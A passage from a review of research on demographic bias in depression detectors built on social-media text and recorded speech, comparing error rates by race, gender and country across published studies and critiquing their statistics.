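A shortage of training data is the simplest explanation for a group's poor results. To test it, Aguirre and colleagues drew equal numbers of people from each group and gradually increased the total, training 25 models at each size. When a group ran out of people, they kept adding people from the others. Scores rose for every group, and the smaller groups kept improving after their own data had run out, so the model learned something from White users that also applied to users of colour. But when the groups were equal in size, errors were still higher for users of colour. Merging three racial groups into one may partly explain this, since a more varied group needs more examples.

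With equal groups, the gap between White men and men of colour shrank from 0.38 to 0.20, but about five-sixths of that came from White men doing worse, a clear case of levelling down. The score for men of colour rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, a change within the margin of error, while every other group's score fell by 0.09 to 0.15. Matching the groups to the surveys was better for men of colour. In one version their score rose to 0.56, which accounts for about half of the narrowing of the gap in that version, although White users of both sexes still lost 0.09. The two surveys disagree about race, but the choice between them made almost no difference.

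They also could not trace the gap to one kind of feature. On CLPsych, a model using only word frequencies scored 0.42 for women of colour, one using only topics scored 0.41, and one using only LIWC counts scored 0.45. The LIWC model had the smallest gaps in error rates, but mainly because it did worse for everyone else.

### The word "I"

Depressed people tend to focus on themselves and their troubles, and many studies have found that they use "I", "me" and "my" more often. Aguirre and colleagues used LIWC counts to check this within each demographic group, combining "I" words and "we" words in one measure. In CLPsych, depressed users of colour used these words no more often than healthy ones. In MULTITASK, the same was true of men of colour. Negative emotion words, anger words and swear words distinguished depressed from healthy users mostly among White users, if at all. However, depressed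 users in every MULTITASK group used anxiety words more.

The combined measure was a poor choice for this test because adding "I" and "we" together can hide a real pattern. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) found that people with more severe depression used "I" more but "we" less. That study avoided the two biggest weaknesses of the Twitter work, because participants stated their own race and completed the PHQ-9.

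The team recruited Black and White English speakers in the United States through Qualtrics, a survey company, and got their consent to analyse their Facebook status updates. They matched the two groups by age and gender. The final sample had 868 people, 434 in each group, and 76% were women. They kept the PHQ-9 as a severity score instead of dividing people into depressed and not depressed, so there are no true positive rates to compare. The paper does not include the number of people in each group who scored 10 or more.

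Use of "I" rose with the severity of depression among White participants but did not change among Black participants. Black participants used "I" more often overall. Use of the word varied about as much from person to person in both groups, so the team could rule out a lack of variation among Black participants as the reason for the difference.

The researchers then grouped co-occurring words into topics and found 23 negative topics that were related to depression scores in the whole sample. Race altered the relationship for five of them:

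- feeling like an outsider ("weirdo", "creep", "belong")
- self-criticism ("mess", "wreck")
- worthlessness ("worthless", "crap")
- anxiety about being an outsider ("terrified", "shy", "misunderstood")
- despair ("begging", "hollow")

Each of these topics was related to depression among White but not Black participants. For the other 18 topics, the relationship did not differ significantly by race. That is weak evidence that those topics work equally well for both groups, but it means the study did not show that every sign of depression is missing from Black users' posts.

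### Training on one group and testing on the other

If the shortage of Black users in earlier datasets were the problem, a model trained only on Black users should work well for them. Rai and colleagues trained a separate model on each group, with similar amounts of data, and tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

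| Features | Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, LIWC counts and topics | White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| | Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT, a language model from 2018 | White participants | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| | Black participants | 0.161 | 0.058 |

The best correlation, 0.392, means that the model accounts for only about 15% of the variation in White participants' scores. For Black participants the figure is under 2% with either training set. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 434 people in each group and a model trained on that same group, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.31 to 0.47 for White participants and from 0.03 to 0.22 for Black participants.

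The model trained on Black participants did better on White participants (0.204) than on Black ones (0.126). This surprised the researchers, but chance could easily have produced a difference of that size. The result that needs explaining is that training on Black users' own posts did not improve predictions for them, so a developer who simply recruited more Black users, in these numbers, would probably not have closed the gap.

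### Are public posts a special case?

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features the study did not measure, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speaking rate. They also suggest that "I" may mean something different to Black and European Americans, citing research that describes European Americans' self-image as independent and Black Americans' as dual. They could not test any of these ideas with their data.

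In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, a letter to the journal that published the study, De Freitas (2024) objects mainly to the first. Facebook is very public, and many people avoid admitting to mental illness there. Black Americans also face prejudice and racism, so De Freitas expects them to save such admissions for private settings such as text messages, conversations and therapy. He adds that posts provide little context, that BERT was trained on a far smaller and narrower body of text than newer models, and that Black Americans differ widely in education, income and culture.

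Privacy is the strongest explanation, because it would explain why training on Black users' posts did not help. If people do not write about their depression in public, no model can detect it in their posts. The explanation based on context is weaker, since the models worked better on White participants' posts from the same platform. BERT's age cannot explain much of the gap either, because simpler features that involve no pre-trained language model did better than BERT in all four comparisons and still showed the gap.

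The two sides are closer than the letter's title suggests. Sunny Rai, the lead author, told Penn Today when the study came out that stigma might keep Black people from showing signs of depression on social media, or that the model might need more data from them. Gupta's Science News article, *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, also reports Rai's view that others should repeat the study outside public spaces. The paper lists its reliance on Facebook as a weakness. The two sides still disagree about how much weight to give the idea that depression is absent from Black people's language altogether, and the study offers no evidence for that beyond Facebook.

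Ryan Boyd, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Gupta that the questionnaire could be at fault, particularly for Black men. If some Black participants under-reported their symptoms, the scores would contain more error and any model's predictions would correlate with them less. This may have happened, but women made up three-quarters of the sample, so it included only about 100 Black men, too few to explain most of the gap.

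Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, randomly assigned 457 US students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience. Students with more depressive symptoms used "I" slightly more when writing about a sad event (correlation 0.15), but there was no relationship among those writing about a happy one (−0.05). People often present themselves positively on social media, so the link between "I" and depression could vanish for any group that mostly posts good news. It is unknown whether Black participants in the Facebook study posted good news more than White participants did, and the student sample, with 46 Black participants, was too small to compare races.

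The pronoun finding also matters for estimates of depression in whole populations. Mayor and Bietti, in *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, analysed about 30 million US tweets by county and found that vocabulary associated with depression was more common among ethnic minorities and in deprived areas. This could reflect real distress, but an index that counts "I" could also be higher where more Black people live even if they are no more depressed than other people, because the Black participants in the Facebook study used "I" more overall.

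### English-speaking users in seven countries

Most Twitter training data is in English, but English-speaking users can live in very different places. For *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected geotagged tweets from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South Africa. They searched for phrases such as "I'm depressed" and "I want to hurt myself", and raters checked whether each disclosure was genuine. The raters reviewed 1,556 of the 16,112 candidates and accepted 267. The dataset also includes 264 control users from the same countries.

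They tested models trained on two older collections, CLPsych and one from a 2017 study by Shen and colleagues. The paper calls the second "Multi-Task Learning", but it is not the MULTITASK collection described above. The better of their two model types was MentalLongformer, a language model suited to long texts about mental health. The table compares its results for the first three countries, the "Global North", with those for the other four, the "Global South". The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, assuming each region had as many controls as depressed users.

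| Training data | Region | Depressed users | TPR | F1 | FPR (approx.) | Balanced accuracy (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLPsych | Global North | 140 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| | Global South | 127 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Shen and colleagues | Global North | 140 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| | Global South | 127 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that depression models do not generalise globally and do worse in the Global South. The CLPsych results support this. The model found far fewer depressed users in the South, and its balanced accuracy there was not much better than chance. With the second training set, the TPR was again higher in the Global North, but the model reached 90% there by flagging nearly everyone, including about three-quarters of the healthy users. Its F1 of 0.68 was barely above the 0.67 that a model would get by flagging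 every user. It separated depressed from healthy users slightly better in the Global South. The TPR gap therefore comes from the threshold, and a developer could narrow it by setting a separate threshold for each region.

The country results are based on few people. The same model found 5 of the 15 depressed Nigerians, 18 of 58 Filipinos, 13 of 19 Indians and 25 of 35 South Africans, compared with 54 of 64 Americans. The paper states that all the models struggled with users from Nigeria and India, yet this one did much better on Indians than on Filipinos. The summary figures for the logistic regression trained on CLPsych are also doubtful. The paper gives TPRs of 0.47 for the North and 0.17 for the South, but its country figures imply about 0.55 and 0.33, which would narrow the gap from 30 percentage points to 22.

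The labels also differ between training and testing. CLPsych users had posted about a diagnosis, while the new test users had said that they felt depressed or wanted to hurt themselves. The broader definition is fairer to people in countries where few receive a diagnosis, but the change of definition could explain some of the drop in performance from the original benchmarks.

The team read through the errors and found that some users mixed English with another language, for example by switching to Tagalog mid-sentence. Twitter's language filter had let these posts through. They found no such mixing in the Global North. General vocabulary differed too, with "god" among the common words for users in Nigeria and India and "work" among those in the Global North. Posts from Nigeria and India may therefore contain fewer of the cues used by a model that learned to detect depression from talk of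 work and sleepless weekdays.

Other studies suggest that people in different countries also describe distress differently. Pendse and Sharma (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Use of Online Mental Health Support Forums*, found that people from the three countries they analysed used less clinical mental health language. A detector trained on people who have announced a diagnosis is likely to rely on such language. Rai et al. (2025) compared Reddit posts about mental health by users in India and in Western countries. The Indian users tended to ask for advice and the Western users for support, and their posts also differed in emotion and in how they referred to past, present and future. Loveys, Torrez and colleagues, in *Cross-cultural differences in language markers of depression online*, studied 1,593 users of a peer-support site who reported having depression, and noted that developers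 of depression classifiers rarely consider culture. These studies make a performance gap plausible, but they compare language, not error rates.

### Gender and individual symptoms

Some newer datasets label sentences with the symptom they express, such as sadness or loss of sleep, rather than labelling the person. A clinician can then see why a model flagged someone. In *The Role of Gender*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Gierschmann (2024) audited one such dataset, BDI-Sen, for gender bias. Its labels are the 21 symptoms of the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. According to the thesis, nobody had previously checked a symptom dataset for gender bias.

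In a thesis, Gierschmann identified users' gender from what they wrote about themselves and found that some symptoms appeared more among one gender, in line with known gender differences. Gierschmann then trained MentalBERT, a language model adapted to mental health text, to recognise the symptoms. For several symptoms, the model's errors differed by gender, mostly in men's favour and most clearly in false positive rates. Gierschmann tried adding training sentences by replacing words with synonyms, translating sentences into another language and back, or repeating existing sentences. Each method reduced the bias but did not remove it.

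These results are hard to compare with the Twitter studies because errors are counted per sentence. A few users who write a lot can supply many sentences, so a gap between women and men could reflect those users' writing habits. A gap in one symptom also does not translate directly into a gap in who gets flagged, because an application would have to combine 21 predictions into one decision.

### What 47 studies reported about their samples

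In *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 studies published after 2010. They found that about 80% had used non-probability samples, for example by searching for keywords such as "depression". More than 90% used English text, 32 of the 47 used Twitter, and only about a third reported where the users lived. The samples ranged from 43 US undergraduates to 70,000 users in seven American cities. No sample represented social-media users in general, as most of the researchers who ran the studies acknowledged.

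Cao and colleagues write that many studies lacked detailed demographic information, but they don't say how many. None of the ten questions they asked about each study concerns results by race, gender or age, so their review doesn't report what share of studies broke down their results by group. An earlier review, which Rai and colleagues cite, found that no study predicting mental illness from social media had accounted for any demographic feature beyond age and gender.

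Technical faults also make it harder to trust comparisons between groups. Eight of the 47 studies either did not properly separate training from test data or did not report how they did it, and only 13 tuned all their models. In Northeastern Global News' *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media*, Cao attributed such mistakes to unfamiliarity with basic standards that computer scientists know but people in other fields may not. Many of the studies came from experts in medicine or psychology.

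The way a model handles negation could affect some groups more than others. In 27 of the 47 studies, the researchers neither gave words such as "not" special processing nor used a model that takes context into account, so "not happy" could count as a happy phrase. African American English often uses two negatives where standard English uses one, which gives a word-counting model more chances to make errors. Cao and colleagues did not examine differences between dialects.

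### Newer language models

The models in these studies are old by current standards. Aguirre and colleagues used logistic regression, and Rai and colleagues used word counts and BERT. Large language models use context far better and were trained on much more varied English, so De Freitas reasonably expected them to interpret Black users' posts better.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has so far concentrated on languages and cultures. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that most work with large language models relies on English data, and that performance can vary substantially across languages and cultural contexts. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) evaluates these models in several languages, while *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) looks at whether they reproduce cultural differences in how people express depression,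 such as an emphasis on physical complaints. A model could perform well across languages and reproduce these cultural differences but still miss more depressed people of one race than of another within the same country.

Fewer studies try to correct gaps between demographic groups than measure them. Junias and colleagues found relatively few studies of methods for reducing bias in models that use social-media text, and they tested their own methods on interview transcripts.

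Repeating the comparisons with a current model is difficult because the data are hard to obtain. Rai and colleagues have published average scores for each language marker, but not the Facebook posts, which participants shared only for the research. According to GroupLens' *Twitter Cross-Cultural Depression Dataset 2024*, the web page for the seven-country test set, the University of Minnesota team is still working with its ethics board on a way to release the data without exposing the users. Twitter has also closed the research access through which the team collected those tweets, so another group could not easily build a similar set.

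## Experiments on recorded speech

People have less control over how they sound than over what they post about their mood, so speech might reveal depression in people who would never write about it. But mood and sex affect many of the same features of the voice, which creates a problem for fairness.

### Features that reflect both mood and sex

The speed at which the vocal folds vibrate sets a voice's pitch, and the throat and mouth amplify certain frequencies, called formants. Women usually have smaller vocal folds and a shorter vocal tract than men, so their pitch and formants are higher. Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, analysed recordings of 30 people speaking in public, alongside a separate study of depression. White women's pitch averaged about 228 Hz and White men's about 125 Hz. Some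 men speak unnaturally low and some women unnaturally high to fit stereotypes, which can widen the gap.

Depression affects the same organs. According to *Association between acoustic speech features and non-severe levels of anxiety and depression*, it increases muscle tension and changes saliva and mucus, which restricts the movements that shape speech. The table compares the usual findings on depression, from this and other reviews, with the differences between the sexes.

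| Feature | In depression | Between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Often lower and less varied, though some studies find no link | Higher in women, with a wider range |
| Formants | Altered | Depend on the length of the vocal tract |
| Jitter and shimmer (small irregularities in the timing and strength of the vibration) | Usually higher | More jitter in men, slightly more shimmer in women |
| Loudness | Conflicting results | No significant difference among the public speakers |
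| Pauses and speech rate | Longer pauses, slower speech | Depend less directly on anatomy |

Pitch can mislead a model trained on both sexes together. In the official DAIC-WOZ training set, 17 of the 31 depressed participants are women, compared with 27 of the 76 healthy ones. With the averages used earlier, 125 Hz for men and 210 Hz for women, the depressed group would average 172 Hz and the healthy group 155 Hz even if depression had no effect on pitch. If depression lowered every depressed participant's pitch by 10 Hz, their group would still average 6 Hz more than the healthy group. A model could then learn to treat a high voice as a sign of depression, even though depression lowers pitch.

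Studying one sex at a time prevents a classifier from using sex as a proxy for depression. *Unraveling the associations between voice pitch and major depressive disorder* compared Chinese women who had recurrent depression with healthy women. The depressed women had lower voices whose pitch changed more slowly, and a classifier using such features had an AUC of 0.90, with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.19. Because all the participants were women, this result is good evidence that depression affects women's voices. Depression may affect men's voices differently. *A deep tensor-based approach for automatic depression recognition from speech utterances* describes earlier research in which shimmer and energy helped to detect depression only in women, and voice quality only in men.

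Several teams have trained a separate model for each gender on DAIC-WOZ and reported better results. But the men's model has only 14 depressed speakers to learn from in the official training set.

### Balancing the training data

Bailey and Plumbley kept a single model and removed the link between gender and depression from its training data by sub-sampling to 14 people for each combination of gender and depression status. They rebuilt DepAudioNet from its published description, because its code was not available, and trained it with and without the sub-sampling. They also built a version that takes the raw sound wave instead of a mel-spectrogram and learns its own filters. They tested the models on a development set of 7 depressed and 12 healthy women, and 5 depressed and 11 healthy men.

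The table shows F1 scores before and after balancing, using the slower of two learning-rate schedules. The last column shows the average of the F1 scores for depressed and for healthy people.

| Model | Depressed women | Depressed men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepAudioNet, mel-spectrogram | 0.64 → 0.45 | 0.28 → 0.32 | 0.63 → 0.55 |
| Raw audio, one filter layer | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.62 → 0.64 |
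| Raw audio, two filter layers | 0.62 → 0.46 | 0.27 → 0.60 | 0.66 → 0.63 |

Bailey and Plumbley infer from the 13–14% fall in DepAudioNet's overall score after gender balancing that the mel-spectrogram lets a model exploit gender, and that raw audio is more robust. A shortage of data does not obviously explain the fall, because DepAudioNet already discards speech from healthy people until the classes are equal. That leaves about 62 people's worth of speech, and balancing by gender reduces it only to 56.

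However, gender is almost useless as a shortcut in the development set, where 7 of the 19 women and 5 of the 16 men are depressed. Flagging every woman and no man would give a balanced accuracy of 0.53 and an average F1 of 0.51. A model that lost only this shortcut should not do much worse, so some of the fall may instead come from losing three depressed women's recordings, or from chance.

Balancing lowered the F1 for depressed women in all six comparisons (three models, two schedules) and raised it for depressed men in five. With only five depressed men, a large change in F1 can come from a few people. A model that finds one of the five and raises one false alarm gets an F1 of about 0.28, while one that finds three and raises two false alarms gets 0.60. Bailey and Plumbley also used the development set to choose the learning rate, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic. They present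 the study as a proof of concept on one dataset and one architecture.

Research on Parkinson's disease also suggests that balanced data may not be enough to prevent bias. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026) used datasets balanced by sex and diagnosis, but in the larger datasets, its models performed significantly better than chance only for women.

### Removing gender from the features

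Yang and colleagues changed the features but not the mix of people. In their depression study, they took 88 standard measurements of each of the 16,906 utterances from the 107 interviews in the official training set, then ranked the measurements by how closely they tracked depression. Of the top 20, 11 also differed significantly between women and men. The top five (four measures of pitch and the width of the third formant) were all among the 20 that differed most by gender. Because the ranking pooled women and men, sex may account for part of the apparent link between pitch and depression, as in the example above.

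A small neural network then classified each utterance, and one flagged utterance was enough to flag the person. Yang and colleagues tested the network by cross-validation, each time on ten people whose speech was not in the training data.

With all 88 original measurements, balanced accuracy was 52.8% for women and 49.9% for men, close to chance. The network flagged only one woman and one man out of 107 people as depressed, so it treated the genders alike only because it missed nearly everyone with depression. Deleting the most gendered measurements raised balanced accuracy a little, but the network still flagged at most 6.6% of women and fewer than 1% of men.

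Adversarial training, in which the network learns to detect depression while hiding the speaker's gender, worked better. The best compromise used the ten measurements most closely related to depression. Balanced accuracy rose to 65.4% for women and 63.0% for men, and the two TPRs differed by 2.4 percentage points.

The model's flags were less reliable for men than for women, even though its detection rates were equal. Yang and colleagues tested whether the share of people flagged differed from the share who were depressed. Their test statistics imply that the model flagged 14 of the 44 women and 20 of the 63 men, or 32% of each gender, which is almost exact statistical parity. However, 39% of the women and 22% of the men were depressed. The balanced accuracies suggest that the model found about nine of the 17 depressed women and seven of the 14 depressed men. If so, about 64% of the women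 it flagged were depressed, compared with 35% of the men it flagged.

Other settings were worse for men. All 13 adversarial versions flagged more men as depressed than actually were, and the excess was statistically significant in ten. The most extreme version flagged 49 of the 63 men. Yang and colleagues chose the best setting by comparing results on the same 107 people, so results for new speakers would probably be less accurate than the 65.4% and 63.0% suggest.

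They regard women's higher rate of depression as a real difference that a good model should preserve, whereas Hu and colleagues treat a model's use of that difference as a bias to subtract.

### Counterfactual inference

Hu and colleagues borrowed counterfactual inference from research on systems that answer questions about pictures. These systems often guess from the wording of the question and ignore the picture. Counterfactual inference corrects for this by estimating the answer a system would give without the picture and subtracting it from the actual answer. Hu and colleagues likewise estimate what a depression model would predict from the speaker's gender without the recording, and subtract that from its actual prediction.

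The method assumes that gender affects the prediction in two ways. Directly, a model may flag a speaker because she is a woman. Indirectly, gender helps the model to interpret the sound, since a pitch of 180 Hz is high for a man and low for a woman. Hu and colleagues want to remove the direct effect and keep the indirect one. Their program works in five steps:

1. A small network receives only the speaker's gender and gives a score to each label, "depressed" and "healthy".
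2. A larger network receives the recording and the gender and gives its own score to each label.
3. For each label, the program adds the two scores and applies a function that squeezes the sum: combined score = log(1 / (1 + e^(−sum))). Training adjusts both networks so that their scores match the true labels.
4. The program repeats step 3 with a learned constant in place of the larger network's scores. The result represents the model's guess about a speaker when it knows only the gender.
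5. It subtracts the result of step 4 from the result of step 3 and chooses the label with the larger remainder.

Suppose the small network gives a woman 0.5 for "depressed" and 0 for "healthy", while the larger network gives her voice 0.2 and 0.4, slightly favouring "healthy". The combined scores are −0.40 for "depressed" and −0.51 for "healthy", so the uncorrected model flags her. If the learned constant is 0, the scores from gender alone are −0.47 and −0.69. Subtracting them leaves 0.07 for "depressed" and 0.18 for "healthy", so the corrected model does not flag her.

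Hu and colleagues tried this with two speech models, including the one discussed in earlier sections, and compared it with sub-sampling and a form of Mixup. The counts in the table reproduce the scores they published for the 47 people in the DAIC-WOZ test set.

| Model and method | Depressed women found (of 7) | Depressed men found (of 7) | Healthy women flagged (of 17) | Healthy men flagged (of 16) | Flagging ratio, women to men |
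|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, uncorrected | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.64 |
| Sub-sampling | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Mixup | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1.37 |
| Counterfactual inference | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Second model, uncorrected | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.92 |
| Sub-sampling | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Mixup | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1.37 |
| Counterfactual inference | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that their method improves both fairness and accuracy. The first model's accuracy rose from 0.681 to 0.702, but that is only one more correct answer (33 instead of 32). After correction, the model raised one fewer false alarm and still found seven depressed people, but these included two more men and two fewer women. The second model also gained one correct answer.

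The imbalance in flagging reversed. At a ratio of 0.72, the model flagged men 1.39 times as often as women, about as far from parity as the 1.37 that Mixup produced in the other direction. Sub-sampling came closest to parity with both models and was the only method with both ratios between 0.80 and 1.20. Hu and colleagues object that it discards information and lowers accuracy. For the first model, the loss was again one person, with 31 classified correctly instead of 32.

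Almost equal shares of the women and men in the test set are depressed, which suits a method that subtracts the effect of gender. Hu and colleagues consider the set a good test of bias for the same reason, since a model that relies on gender will do badly on it. In a clinic where depression really is more common among women, subtracting the effect of gender could make the predictions less accurate. The method also requires each new speaker's gender, so it raises the same legal question as separate thresholds.

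### A more accurate model with a wider gap

Estevez and colleagues compared simple models built on features that a clinician could understand, then checked whether the most accurate one worked equally well for women and men. They did not try to correct bias. They pooled E-DAIC's recordings, left out four faulty sessions and randomly assigned 80% of the participants to training and 20% to testing. They trained three types of model on sets of 15 features, using five methods to select the features, one of which was random selection.

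Fourteen of the 15 combinations had accuracies between 64% and 72%. Calling all 54 people in the test set healthy would have been correct for 67% of them. The other combination, a neural network using features selected with LIME, reached 82%. LIME estimates how much each feature affects a model's individual predictions. The network's most important feature was the delay before a participant answered a question, which fits the slowing of thought and movement seen in depression. The selected features also included three measures of pitch and two of formants, so sex could still affect the predictions.

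The table gives the normalised expected cost (NEC, where lower is better) for the neural network with each set of features reported by gender.

| How the team chose the features | Women (24) | Men (30) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Statistical tests | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| SHAP, a technique similar to LIME | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| Loss of accuracy when a feature is scrambled | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

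The LIME model was the most accurate of the four and had the widest gender gap, but it also performed best for women. Choosing the model with the narrowest gap would have raised the cost from 0.64 to 0.83 for women and from 0.40 to 0.88 for men. Men's larger gain does not harm women, so it is better to keep the LIME model and investigate why it makes more errors among women.

The comparison between women and men relies on few errors. The published NEC values fit a test set with ten depressed women and eight depressed men, in which the LIME model made on average 6.4 errors among the 24 women and 3.2 among the 30 men. If the model were equally accurate for women and men, a split as uneven as six errors to three would arise by chance about one time in six. The NEC also weighted both kinds of error equally, so it does not show whether the model missed depressed women or flagged healthy ones.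 Choosing the best of 15 combinations by their results on these 54 people probably also makes it look better than it is.

### Speakers the model has not heard before

All four teams tested their models on people who were not in the training data. Many other teams did not, and some of them reported accuracies above 90% on DAIC-WOZ. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that accuracy comes from leakage. They cut the 189 interviews into 6,545 segments and set aside 38 speakers. The test set was 714 segments, half of those from the 38 speakers.

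The team then trained each model on two sets of 5,117 segments. The first contained none of the 38 speakers. The second replaced 714 of those segments with the half of the 38 speakers' segments that was not used for testing. Since the amount of training data and the test set stayed the same, any difference in accuracy comes from including the test speakers in the training data.

| Model (pre-trained speech network adapted to depression) | Speakers heard in training | New speakers | New speakers, after adversarial removal of identity |
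|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0, final layer | 97.7% | 58.7% | 62.4% |
| Wav2vec 2.0, all layers combined | 98.3% | 70.3% | 66.6% |
| XLS-R with 88 standard voice measurements | 67.0% | 58.7% | 54.8% |

One model's scores are consistent with giving every segment the same answer, and imply that doing so is 54.8% accurate. On new speakers, the first model in the table was therefore only four percentage points more accurate than a constant answer.

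The two models with almost perfect accuracy could also pick out the speaker from the 38 people more than 90% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. Each person in DAIC-WOZ gave one interview and has one label, so a model that recognises a voice from its training data can give the right label without detecting depression. Yeh and colleagues compare the overlapping set-up with a clinic that sees the same patient repeatedly. But a real patient's depression can lift between visits, and a model that relied on recognising the voice would go on flagging them.

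Leakage hides gaps between groups. If a model recognises every test speaker, it reproduces every label, giving a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 for both women and men. With 97.7% accuracy, only about 17 of the 714 segments are wrong, which leaves little room for a gap. A detector that could fail badly on new patients would therefore pass a fairness audit on leaky data.

Bailey and Plumbley, Yang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Estevez and colleagues measured gaps between women and men, but most of the detectors they tested barely separate depressed from healthy people. A weak detector still flags some people, and its choices then depend on whatever else it has learned from the voice, including the speaker's sex. Small changes to the training data or the features can therefore reverse the gap, as they did for Hu and colleagues' models. The measured gaps are better evidence about these particular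 models than about how hard depression is to hear in women or men.

*Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, October 2026) suggests why the detectors are weak. The team measured the pitch, pitch range, loudness and duration of each word and averaged them for each speaker. In DAIC-WOZ, the averages were very stable, with those from two halves of the same interview correlating at 0.84 to 0.996. Yet none of the four correlated with PHQ-8 scores by more than 0.044, and the team could rule out correlations above 0.16.

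They also followed 219 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attack and kept video diaries for up to 90 days. Day-to-day changes in a person's prosody did not track their symptoms of post-traumatic stress (correlations were at most 0.04). All such measurements are stable partly because of the speaker's sex and the microphone, so a detector built on them has plenty of information about who is speaking but very little about how ill they are.

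The result for pitch may understate the effect of depression. The correlations appear to pool women and men, and women in DAIC-WOZ have both higher voices and higher PHQ-8 scores. This would link high pitch with high scores, which could cancel out any lowering of pitch by depression. The team also tested only four features, one at a time, and acknowledges that it could have missed a small difference confined to the 56 depressed participants. The study of Chinese women found much stronger effects, in people with recurrent illness and with no sex differences to confound the results.

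A voice model's measured accuracy also depends on which depression questionnaire it is tested against. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* tested one model on a single set of recordings of pregnant women, using two questionnaires. The AUC was 0.645 against a version of the Edinburgh postnatal scale, which concentrates on mood, but 0.510, or chance, against the PHQ-8, which also asks about sleep, appetite and energy, all of which pregnancy affects. A voice detector might therefore seem to fail one group because the questionnaire measures something different in that group.

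### Larger samples of new speakers

Depression detectors can perform better on people outside their training data when they are trained on far more people. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested a product from Kintsugi, a San Francisco company. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held shares in it. The study recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Each recorded at least 25 seconds of speech in answer to "How was your day?" and completed the PHQ-9. The company trained the model on 10,442 people and evaluated it on the other 4,456. The tool did not classify 920 of those and recommended further evaluation instead.

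| Group | TPR (95% interval) | FPR (95% interval) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0% (71.4–76.5) | 31.1% (28.6–33.8) | 71.5% |
| Men | 59.3% (54.0–64.4) | 16.1% (13.3–19.2) | 71.6% |
| Under 60 | 71.9% (69.5–74.2) | 28.2% (26.1–30.4) | 71.9% |
| 60 and over | 63.4% (54.3–71.9) | 13.2% (9.0–18.4) | 75.1% |

Judging from the intervals, the first two rows are based on about 1,100 depressed women and 340 depressed men, so the gender gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is in the same direction as in Hu and colleagues' uncorrected models, which also missed more depressed men and flagged more healthy women.

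Mazur and colleagues offer two explanations. Men made up only 27% of the training data, so the model may have learned too little about them. Or it may have learned to associate a masculine voice with a lower risk of depression. The second explanation fits the balanced accuracies better. If the model had learned too little about men, it should be worse at telling depressed men from healthy ones, but it did this equally well for both sexes. It seems simply to give men lower scores, so the same cut-offs flag fewer of them. A lower cut-off for men would raise their TPR and FPR towards the women's, narrowing both gaps.

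Differences by race followed a similar pattern. Hispanic speakers had the highest TPR (80%) and the highest FPR (31%), and Asian and Pacific Islander speakers had the lowest TPR (67%) and the lowest FPR (23%). The company did not report results for race and gender combined.

A shortage of men in the training data probably contributed to worse results for men in a Brazilian study. Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, trained seven models on voice messages from 37 depressed women, 8 depressed men and 41 healthy volunteers. They tested the models on 74 other people, whom psychiatrists had assessed in a structured interview. When participants described their past week, the best model for women had an AUC of 0.92 and classified 33 of 36 women correctly. The best AUC for men was 0.75. The highest accuracy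 for men, 28 of 35 (80%), came from recordings of them counting from one to ten.

Moving the threshold cannot close this gap, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Otani and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of men in training, and suggest that norms of masculinity may also lead men to put less emotion into their voices. The counting task fits that idea, since it involves no personal disclosure and the men's AUC was slightly higher on it. However, the test set had only 16 depressed men, and the confidence intervals for the men's AUCs are wide and overlap across the two tasks.

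### Removing the speaker's identity

If detectors rely on the speaker's identity, one remedy is to train them not to. Researchers first developed this approach, called speaker disentanglement, mainly to protect patients' privacy. In *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement*, Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave DepAudioNet a second task, identifying which of the 107 training speakers was talking. As in the adversarial removal of gender, they trained the network to detect depression well and identify speakers poorly, with λ setting the weight of the second goal.

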